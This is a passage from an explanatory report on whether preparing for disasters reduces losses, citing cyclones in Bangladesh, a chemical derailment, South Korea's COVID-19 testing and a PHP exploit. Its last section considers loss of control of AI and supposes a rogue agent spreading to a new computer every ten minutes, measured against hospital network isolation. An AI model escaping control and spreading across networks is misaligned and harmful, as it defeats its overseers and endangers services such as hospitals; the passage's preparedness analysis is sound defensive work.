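By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Attackers therefore had a working method within five days of the fixes. Quick fixes and temporary closures may have prevented wider harm, but attackers may have been slow, or some break-ins may have gone unnoticed. Comparing sites that updated on the first day with similar sites that waited a week would give better evidence of whether updating quickly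 prevented harm.

### Whether preparation reduces losses

The best evidence comes from natural hazards that strike the same places repeatedly. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, also very powerful, killed about 3,400 there in 2007, although the population had roughly doubled. Between the two storms, the country had built shelters, improved forecasts and trained volunteers to spread warnings. Embankments, better roads and differences between the storms explain some of the fall in deaths, but a reduction this large is hard to explain without the warnings and shelters.

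Economic studies also support spending before a disaster. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that American federal grants for reducing disaster damage saved about $6 for every $1 spent. This modelled estimate applies to natural hazards and mostly concerns measures such as stronger buildings, so it does not show the value of emergency plans or exercises.

Industrial accidents provide fewer events to compare. In 1979 a train carrying chlorine and other chemicals derailed and caught fire in Mississauga, Canada. Officials evacuated more than 200,000 people and nobody died. The evacuation was sensible, but nobody knows how many people would have died without it.

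The studies of national preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths showed mixed evidence for pandemic preparedness, but the evidence for specific preparations is stronger. After an outbreak of MERS in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that laboratories could quickly use new tests in an emergency. By late February 2020 it was testing thousands of people a day, while many richer countries were still struggling to start. Other differences between the countries also affected their results, so this is good evidence that the change sped up testing but weaker evidence of how many lives it saved.

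There is no evidence yet that any plan or power reduces losses from loss of control of AI. Exercises have mainly shown what people do not know. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises and found that participants had quite different ideas of what loss of control would involve.

Organisations can still measure whether they are getting faster at steps that would matter, such as isolating a network, cancelling stolen passwords and restoring records from a clean backup. Suppose an agent reaches one new computer every ten minutes. If practice cuts the time a hospital takes to isolate its network from six hours to one, the agent would reach 6 computers instead of 36.
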